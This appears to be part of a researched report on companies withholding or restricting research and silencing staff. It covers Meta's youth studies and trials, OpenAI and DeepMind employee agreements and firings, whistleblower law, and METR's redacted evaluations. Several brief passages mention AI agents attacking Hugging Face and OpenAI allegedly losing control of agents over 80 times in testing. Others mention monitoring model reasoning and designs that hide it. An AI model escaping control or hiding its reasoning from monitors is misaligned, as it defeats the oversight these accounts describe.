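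Dani Lever, a Meta spokesperson, told The Washington Post that privacy rules require a company to delete information from children under 13 if it lacks verifiable consent from a parent. Sattizahn replied that his team had not interviewed the child or recorded anything that could identify them, and that the child's mother had agreed to discuss what happened. He said Meta itself had described the material as "too risky" to keep.

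He may be too confident about the law. European privacy rules cover information about any identifiable person, whoever provides it, and a company that has recruited a mother for an interview can probably work out who her child is. But if the mother consented, as he says, Lever's explanation doesn't fit the case. Even if Meta had to delete the interview, it could have kept a one-sentence record, without the family's details, that a parent had reported sexual demands on a child. Whether Meta kept any such record matters more than whether it deleted the recording or notes.

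### Nearly 180 approved studies

Meta told Roll Call that the researchers had leaked documents selectively to create "a false narrative". It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety and well-being.

That is about four studies a month, which is good evidence that Meta had not stopped doing this research. Sattizahn answered that nobody had claimed it had, and that he and the other five had done many of the 180 studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about. A survey of teenagers still counts as an approved study of youth safety even if a lawyer has removed its questions about sexual harassment.

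Meta also denied that its lawyers could approve or reject projects, and said the lawyers never edited results. Sattizahn called this a falsehood. Someone could easily settle the dispute by comparing each study before and after the lawyers saw it. The senators asked Meta for every research application about minors under the Social Issues Protocol, with the reasons for any rejection or change.

For now, the researchers have stronger evidence than Meta on whether lawyers closely controlled the research. Six people swore that they did and supplied documents, while Meta has responded mostly with a general denial and a total figure. The researchers' claims about motive are less secure, because they worked on their disclosure together and so aren't fully independent witnesses, and because lawyers rarely give frank reasons for their instructions.

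The senators mention AI only briefly in their letter. They cite a Meta survey from December 2023 or earlier, in which parents wanted more safeguards on their children's use of generative AI, and ask for Meta's other research on whether its AI tools harm children. They don't allege that anyone altered the survey.

### Project Mercury

Meta started Project Mercury in 2019 to study how its apps affected political polarisation, news consumption, well-being and everyday social life, according to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). In 2020 its scientists and Nielsen, a survey company, tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. An internal document reported that these people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less.

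The experiment became public in November 2025, when Motley Rice, a law firm representing school districts, quoted internal documents in a brief. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the lawyers' allegation that Meta called off further work, published nothing and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. An unnamed researcher disagreed, writing that "the Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison", followed by an unhappy face.

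Another employee's message attracted more attention because it mentioned tobacco. Insurance Journal describes the employee as worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. LegalReader gives a longer version, in which the employee asks whether Meta would look like those companies "if the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak". The "if" suggests that the employee may have written this before knowing the results. If so, the message shows that someone at Meta foresaw that a bad result might be hidden, but not that the result was bad or that anyone had decided to hide it.

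The school districts' lawyers also accused Meta of lying to Congress when it said it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. This charge is weaker, because a study of people who left Facebook for a week doesn't necessarily measure harm to teenage girls. Neither article gives the participants' ages, how many took part or how much better they felt.

All of these quotations come from a brief arguing the plaintiffs' case. When the plaintiffs filed it, the complete documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal, and accused them of relying on "cherry-picked quotes".

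### Expectation effects

Stone's main reply was that the experiment couldn't separate the effects of quitting Facebook from the effects of expecting to feel better.

In an experiment, people often feel what they expect to feel. Drug researchers deal with this by giving some patients a dummy pill, so nobody knows who got the real one. But people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Suppose volunteers rate their mood out of 10, and after a week without Facebook their average has risen from 6.0 to 6.4, while the average for people who kept using it stays at 6.0. The extra 0.4 could come from not using the app, or from expecting to feel better after reading many articles about how bad it is.

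According to Stone, Meta ran the Nielsen experiment as a pilot to test whether its design could overcome this problem. He said it could not, so Meta stopped. The pilot showed only that people who "believed using Facebook was bad for them" felt better after leaving, which public research had already found.

The brief gives this explanation some support. The remark about the "existing media narrative", which Motley Rice presented as an excuse, also reads like a description of an expectation effect, since participants who had seen the bad press would expect to benefit from quitting. If so, Meta had this objection at the time, before the lawsuit.

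Still, Stone's reply assumes that the belief caused the improvement. People who think Facebook is bad for them may think so because it is. Someone who gets headaches from red wine will expect to feel better without it, and will, but that doesn't mean the headaches were imaginary. A link between what people believed and how they felt isn't enough to support his claim. Meta could test it, for example, by giving a reassuring article about Facebook to randomly chosen participants before they quit and seeing whether they benefited less.

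Other researchers have reduced the problem without eliminating it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reported two experiments from before the 2020 American election, part of the joint research between Meta and academics. The experiments compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. Everyone had therefore joined a study about leaving social media, which lowered the risk of a spurious result, according to Dnews' *Τι θα συμβεί αν κλείσουμε Facebook και Instagram για 6 εβδομάδες;*. But the people who stayed away longer knew they were doing so, and could still expect more benefit.

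Allcott and colleagues measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Dnews compares this to 3.8 percent of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, and NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks. Here's What Researchers Found* reports that it didn't hold up under stricter statistical tests. Because the comparison group also took a week off, we can't use these experiments to determine whether the one-week improvement in Project Mercury was real, but they do make it more plausible that quitting Facebook has a small real benefit.

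They also show that a study with this weakness can be worth publishing, even when Meta is involved. Meta's reply is a reasonable explanation for not paying for a larger version of Project Mercury, but a less convincing one for keeping the pilot secret, since the company could have published the results with the same warning Stone gave in 2025.

Companies don't normally publish failed pilots, and outside researchers had already found something similar. NDTV mentions a 2015 Danish experiment with 1,095 people, in which a week's break from Facebook raised life satisfaction, and a larger American experiment from 2019 with a similar result. But parents and legislators would probably have paid more attention to the same finding from Facebook's own scientists, so Meta had more reason to keep it private.

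Meta and its critics therefore agree that the unfavourable result existed and that Meta didn't publish it. They disagree about whether the result meant anything and why Meta kept it private. Stone's explanation about method and the plaintiffs' explanation about reputation could both be true.

### What the trials of 2026 established

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. It also found that Meta had knowingly harmed young users' mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps, according to KIOS's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The penalty was $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state wanted.

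That is the closest any of these verdicts comes to finding that Meta hid unfavourable information. But a company can conceal what it knows without interfering in its research, for instance by describing its apps as safer than its own reports suggest. New Mexico's case also relied on investigators who posed as children online, so the jury had evidence that didn't come from Meta's researchers. Meta said it would appeal and that it was open about the difficulty of removing harmful content. In August a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

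A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors thought both companies knew their products could harm minors and failed to warn users properly. They also found "malice, oppression or fraud", though not unanimously. They awarded the woman a total of $6 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta. Meta responded that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

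Jurors may have seen Project Mercury. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* lists, among the evidence in the two trials, a halted study in which using Facebook less reduced depression and anxiety. If jurors did see Project Mercury, they had more information about it than the few sentences in Motley Rice's brief. However, a verdict of negligence doesn't show what they thought of one study, and the Los Angeles plaintiff's complaint was about Instagram and YouTube.

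The lawsuit most likely to test the allegation never reached a jury because Meta settled it in May. Breathitt County, a rural school district in Kentucky, brought the suit, which had the first scheduled trial among the cases in which Motley Rice filed its brief. CNA's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district’s lawsuit* puts Meta's share at $9 million and says that a case from Tucson, Arizona, should go to trial in February.

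Two state trials in the summer produced more testimony about Meta's research. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that one of Meta's largest internal studies had documented widespread harmful experiences among young Instagram users. *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports his claim that the company restricted internal access to the findings and didn't disclose them to the public. This is a third allegation of withheld research, separate from those about Project Mercury and the virtual reality work.

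Béjar also testified for a group of states in Oakland, California. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) quotes him saying safety was "not a meaningful priority", although he had seen several internal studies of the risks to teenagers. That complaint is about ignoring research rather than suppressing it. Meta's lawyer told the court that the company had tried to address the risks and hadn't deceived anyone about them.

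The Oakland trial ended on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety measures (Scripps News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*, 2026). Tennessee's case was also settled (Hall, *Internal Meta documents were at the center*, 2026). Neither settlement is a finding by a judge or jury that Meta withheld research, though the $17 billion sum suggests that Meta feared losing badly.

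### How a leak can reduce later research

On 14 September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published an article based on research that Frances Haugen, then an anonymous source, had taken from Facebook (now Meta). Senators had already asked for the company's research on teenagers. Facebook refused, saying the research was "kept confidential to promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally" (Fortune, 2021).

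The next day Zuckerberg emailed senior executives. He wrote that recent events had made him consider changing "our approach to research and analytics around social issues", according to a Verge report reposted by Digitpatrox. His subject line included "privileged and confidential", but New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email, and it became public in February 2026.

Zuckerberg thought that studying harm to its users had exposed Meta to criticism. iPhone in Canada's *Mark Zuckerberg Slams Apple for Dodging Teen Health Scrutiny* (2026) quotes him as writing that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", and he thought it had escaped the same criticism. He also complained that reporting more child sexual abuse material "makes it seem like there's more of that behavior on our platforms". 9to5Mac (2026) objected that Apple doesn't run social networks, so it has less reason to study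 them.

That objection is fair, but Zuckerberg's point about incentives is still a good one. Suppose two companies have equally harmful apps, but only one surveys its users and finds the harm. If the findings leak, that company will face angry headlines and perhaps a jury that sees the survey as proof that it knew, while the other can truthfully say that it has no evidence. Unless something else penalizes companies for not looking, the first company's managers will learn to do less of this research.

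Particle's *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* says the emails show that Meta considered centralising access to sensitive studies, outsourcing them and disbanding some teams, with centralisation the favoured option. Particle only summarises other outlets' reports, and it adds that Meta says it remains committed to transparent research. The emails also don't prove that Meta went on to do less research.

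The virtual reality researchers told Congress that Meta began using lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies after the scrutiny of 2021, according to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Sattizahn blames the reaction to Haugen's leak for this stricter control and for policies that stopped researchers from collecting useful data. The timing and Zuckerberg's email support him, but the leak can't explain everything, because Meta had stopped Project Mercury the year before.

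Meta's defenders reasonably complain that people misread leaked research. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reported that in August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research, because the leak had shown him it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". For example, the best-known number from 2021 came from a finding, quoted by The Wall Street Journal, that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. iPhone in Canada reported this as 32 percent of teenage girls feeling worse about their bodies after using the app. If the original figure covered only girls who already felt bad, and 40 percent of girls did, it would amount to about 13 percent of all girls.

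But secrecy makes this kind of mistake more likely, because readers who see only a leaked slide usually can't check who answered a question, as they could with the full report.

Outside researchers can't easily replace the studies that a company decides not to do. In January 2024 Meta announced a scheme with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, that would give academics some Instagram data for research on well-being. Sattizahn argues that Meta kept an effective veto because it could evaluate each request for data. The data also left out the posts and messages that people had seen. This protects privacy, but a researcher who doesn't know whether a girl spent an hour looking at diet videos or her friends' holiday photos will struggle to explain why she felt worse afterwards.

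Sattizahn wants Meta to put its internal research reports in a public archive, with personal and proprietary details removed. This would make finished studies harder to hide, but by itself it would also give Meta another reason not to start them. He also proposes a government mandate for independent research with access to the company's data. That would address the problem better because Meta could no longer avoid embarrassing findings by choosing not to do the research.

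## Contracts and dismissals that limit what staff can say

Most of the disputes described so far became public because an insider talked. Someone leaked "Stronger Baselines", seven scientists told the Financial Times about DeepMind's rules, and six researchers gave Congress documents about Meta's headsets. If a developer can keep its staff quiet, outsiders may never learn that a study existed.

Since 2024, employees have complained that contracts or dismissals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind discourage people from speaking. Hardly anyone involved has named a study that either company hid, so these cases are poor evidence that research was withheld. They matter because employees who could lose their savings or jobs by speaking may not report suppressed research. A lack of complaints is therefore much weaker evidence that little research is suppressed than it would be if employees could speak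 freely.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had forecast AI progress for OpenAI, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of a New York Times story. AIWI puts it at about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth.

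Few people would give up that much money to be free to criticise a former employer, especially if they had nothing to say yet. But if a researcher signed in April and heard in June that OpenAI had shelved her last project, she would already have given up the right to complain about it.

After Vox reported on the agreements, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about them. OpenAI said it had never taken back a former employee's vested equity and never would. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and to release the people who had signed it. The promise about equity was valuable to former staff, but the claim about the past is less reassuring, because OpenAI had no occasion to take equity back if everyone who signed kept quiet.

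It is hard to tell how many people OpenAI released. In June 2024, Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* described it as unclear whether the clause still bound some of them. AIWI cites a post on the forum LessWrong, according to which more than 500 former employees had been bound for life and only five had publicly confirmed their release. But most people have no reason to announce their release, so the number released could be far higher. Brundage, for one, felt able to complain publicly about OpenAI's publishing constraints in October 2024.

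OpenAI's reversal dealt with non-disparagement clauses, and even a complete release from them would have done little to let staff disclose withheld research. Those clauses restrict criticism, even when it is based on public information, but sharing private information of any kind, including praise, is restricted by confidentiality agreements. Someone released from the clause but still bound by a confidentiality agreement could say that OpenAI is careless about safety, but not that her team measured a serious problem in March and a vice-president stopped the paper.

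People also worried that the agreements might have kept information from the government. Whistleblower Network News reported that anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint against OpenAI in 2024 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five senators then asked Altman about employee agreements that may have discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators, and whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. The Information later connected the complaint to the exit agreements and noted that OpenAI had removed the policy.

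Restricting staff from talking to regulators would be more serious than restricting them from talking to reporters. A company can plausibly argue that a newspaper would print its trade secrets, but a regulator can read a study in confidence.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Seven gave their names. The other six, all current or former OpenAI employees, stayed anonymous. Kokotajlo said the current employees among them feared retaliation. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

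The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that, without effective regulation, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside the companies. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

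They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by blocking vested financial benefits.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns about risk with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
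4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed. An engineer who loses an argument about a test might sincerely think that nobody listened. The signatories agreed that staff should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but said staff should be free to go to the public until then.

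The signatories wrote in the letter that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their models can and can't do, how well their safeguards work and how great the risks of different harms are. They said that companies have only weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with civil society, and that not all of them will do so voluntarily. That information surely includes test results, so the signatories were warning that companies could withhold unfavourable findings. They named no study in the letter, and they didn't accuse any particular company of withholding findings or of blocking, delaying or rewriting a paper.

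The warning is also better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry. TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two came from Google DeepMind, and one of them had previously worked at Anthropic.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She added that employees could already raise concerns through channels including an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. A hotline doesn't address the signatories' main objection if only people who work for the company receive the reports, though it is useful for complaints such as one about a bullying manager.

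OpenAI later updated its policy on whistleblower complaints, after Anthropic took similar steps, according to The Information. But the same article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which The Information doesn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

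### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. All three dispute the company's account, and Balesni called the firings "pretextual".

The technical background to the dispute is how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Since late 2024 OpenAI has sold models that write out their steps on an internal scratchpad before they answer. Researchers can read the scratchpad for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while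 writing down fewer steps.

The Wall Street Journal gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject before he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

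On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Security staff called the three researchers, among others, to meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

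Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. All three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

#### OpenAI's account and theirs

OpenAI said publicly that it had "parted ways" with the three researchers after finding that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports.

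Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit that was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI had made Korbak the technical contact for that investigation, so talking to METR was part of his job. He says OpenAI put nothing in writing and didn't tell him which messages it objected to.

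OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work, asked the company nearly a year ago to remove that access, and then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

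OpenAI's vague explanation gives the researchers' charge some support. All three had also been pressing the company on safety, and two had helped investigate its most embarrassing incident. But employers seldom publish the details of a dismissal, partly because the people they fired may sue. OpenAI also had reason to look for a leak, since someone had apparently told a reporter about Astra's design.

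In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, KJZZ reports. If OpenAI fired people simply for voicing worries, it would probably have had many others to fire. But a company may object more to one of its researchers talking privately with an auditor than to a public letter signed by a thousand people.

The use of disappearing messages doesn't show whether the researchers leaked anything, because a leaker would want messages deleted and so would anyone worried about hackers. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them as evidence.

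The firings could also have been an honest mistake. Balesni said part of him wished the cause was a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. On the public evidence, this is about as plausible as either side's account. In April 2024, OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In that case too, the public could not see the document that would have shown who was right.

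Like DeepMind's publication rules, a rule against leaks can hide bad news by accident. An employee who wants to warn people that a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read will struggle to do so without revealing something about the design.

#### The effect on colleagues

Korbak said that former colleagues had told the three dismissed researchers they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. In their letter to OpenAI after the dismissal, the researchers said that abrupt terminations like theirs were "chilling" the company's open culture. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

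These reports are second-hand and come from people with a grievance. No current employee has confirmed them under their own name in these accounts, though frightened employees would be unlikely to do so. An unnamed OpenAI research leader tried to reassure staff in an internal memo, writing that the company does not "terminate employees for raising concerns" and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

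Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings give cautious employees a reason to say less. The spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved way to communicate and that using it was not the sole reason for the firings, which implies it was one reason. Employees now know that messaging an outside safety researcher on an unapproved app can contribute to getting them fired. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would help OpenAI too, because employees who know what they may say are less likely to say something they shouldn't.

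Leak investigations may also have become much better at identifying people. AIWI collected an anonymous report from February 2026 that describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare leaked news stories with internal records and work out which employees had seen the information. Any company with valuable secrets will look for leakers, but this method works equally well whether the leaked file is a new model's design or a study of the harm an older model caused.

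#### What has happened since

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They gave the company until 13 November to answer. These are the right questions, because nobody outside the dispute currently knows what information is at issue.

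The lawmakers also raised a matter closer to withheld findings. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the group. The warnings were staff opinions rather than a study, but if the account is correct, Congress asked OpenAI about its security problems and learned of these important warnings from a newspaper rather than from the company.

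On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, even a state that can subpoena documents may depend on employees to tell it what to ask for.

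Outside evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

### DeepMind's lifetime clause

Some British DeepMind contracts include a lifetime ban on criticising Google. The ban attracted attention on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said that in principle she could never criticise the company and that people were "scared of retaliation".

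Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over military work, posted the clause online the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. IBTimes UK reports that he said he raised the problem through a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed.

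Liguori's interview prompted current employees to check their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. One told The Washington Post, in a remark NDTV repeats, that staff speaking out is often "the only way that people find out about the harms and potential harms".

Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new employees no longer extended the ban beyond their employment. Google also said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that staff could take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

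This helps new employees more than existing ones. A new recruit can criticise Google after leaving, though not while working there. Someone who joined in 2024 still has the lifetime ban in their contract and must rely on an executive's word that Google won't enforce it. A later executive could change that policy, so a former employee deciding in 2031 whether to describe a blocked paper would have to guess whether Google would enforce the ban. Staff were asking Google to amend the existing contracts, but it hadn't said whether it would.

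One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". A lawyer may instead have copied a broad clause into a standard contract without anyone thinking hard about it, but the clause would intimidate a nervous scientist about as much either way.

Liguori and Kirsch both spoke despite the clause, but they had resigned on principle over military work, which was already in the news. Neither is reported to have alleged that DeepMind suppressed a study. A scientist who wants another job in the industry, and whose only complaint is that a manager withheld a table of test scores, has less reason to risk speaking.

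### What the law protects

The law overrides some of these contracts, but how far depends on what the employee wants to reveal.

Suppose a developer tests a tutoring chatbot on 600 pupils. Half use it for a term and average 61 percent in a maths exam, while the other half do ordinary homework and average 66. The company has never claimed that the chatbot raises marks, and nobody was hurt. A manager decides not to publish the result. One of the researchers thinks schools should know, resigns, and wants to describe what the test found. Her contract contains a confidentiality agreement and a lifetime non-disparagement clause.

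If she works in Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any part of her contract that would stop her from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if she reasonably believes that the information is in the public interest and tends to show one of the failures listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Her study probably passes the public-interest test, but learning less maths isn't one of those failures, so the contract still binds her. Disclosures to the press also have to meet stricter conditions than disclosures to an employer or regulator.

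She would have a better case with a study showing that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to people who write in broken English, because such advice can endanger health even if no law forbids it. British law therefore protects some reports of legal conduct, but not every result that the public would want to know.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first US state law with AI whistleblower protections, according to AIWI. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate, and may not punish them for it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from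 a "catastrophic risk". Broadly, this is the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The maths study falls far short of this threshold, and the medical study may too, because its harm would consist of many separate errors.

The state's older whistleblower law, which Chatterjee used against Google, doesn't help her either unless she has reason to think the company broke a law.

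The European Union's general rules protect people who report breaches of EU law, and its AI Act applies those rules to breaches of the act. An employee who believes a developer gave regulators false test results would have a strong claim to protection. A researcher whose company kept a maths study private would first have to identify a duty the company had broken by doing so.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is before the US Congress. As introduced in 2025, it would protect employees who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. The Act would fill much of the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories described, because it would cover dangers that aren't yet illegal. The danger provision wouldn't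 cover less serious problems, such as a chatbot that teaches maths slightly worse than homework does.

There are good reasons for the law not to protect the disclosure of every unfavourable finding. If it did, a disgruntled employee could publish a badly run pilot the day after it finished, giving companies another reason not to run pilots. Even the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter asked only for freedom to raise "risk-related" concerns, which might not cover the maths study. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised them for free, argued that employees of AI companies should be able to discuss risks and potential harms freely, which is narrower than a freedom to publish any result.

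Existing laws may also change. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill that would cancel most of the main AI laws passed by California, Illinois and New York. The state powers he lists include requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations and report incidents. SB 53's whistleblower protections are a different kind of rule, so they might survive.

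An employee can lose a great deal by speaking out, even with the law on their side. AIWI reports that Lukasz Krupski raised safety concerns at the carmaker Tesla and was then put under surveillance and disciplined. He brought two legal cases, won both and received about £10,000, but AIWI says he is still out of work.

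## What outside evaluators were not allowed to publish, 2026

Employees can lose their jobs for describing a developer's private research. Outside evaluators face less risk because they don't work for the developer and are expected to publish. But to see private data, they usually have to let the developer limit what goes into their reports.

The evaluator METR published a series of reports on such terms in 2026. In the most important, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic agrees that it redacted a lot, but there is disagreement over whether it should have and how far readers can trust what remains.

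### What each side gives up

Anyone can test a released model. A developer can also give an evaluator access to unreleased models, their written reasoning, internal test scores and interviews with staff. In exchange, the developer gets some power over the report, which may range from commenting on a draft to removing private information or stopping publication.

Developers have a real reason to want this power, because METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and a careless remark could reveal one company's secrets to another. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR describes sorting what it knows into six levels of sensitivity. At the strictest level, only the researchers doing the work know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR's *Updates* page lists two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers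 stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

This secrecy also causes problems inside METR, because a colleague who doesn't know about a project can't point out its mistakes or notice that a company is pressuring the people running it.

METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments. It accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. A developer therefore can't threaten METR's budget, but it can refuse METR future access, which donations can't replace.

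### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much Anthropic's AI models were speeding up its AI research. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

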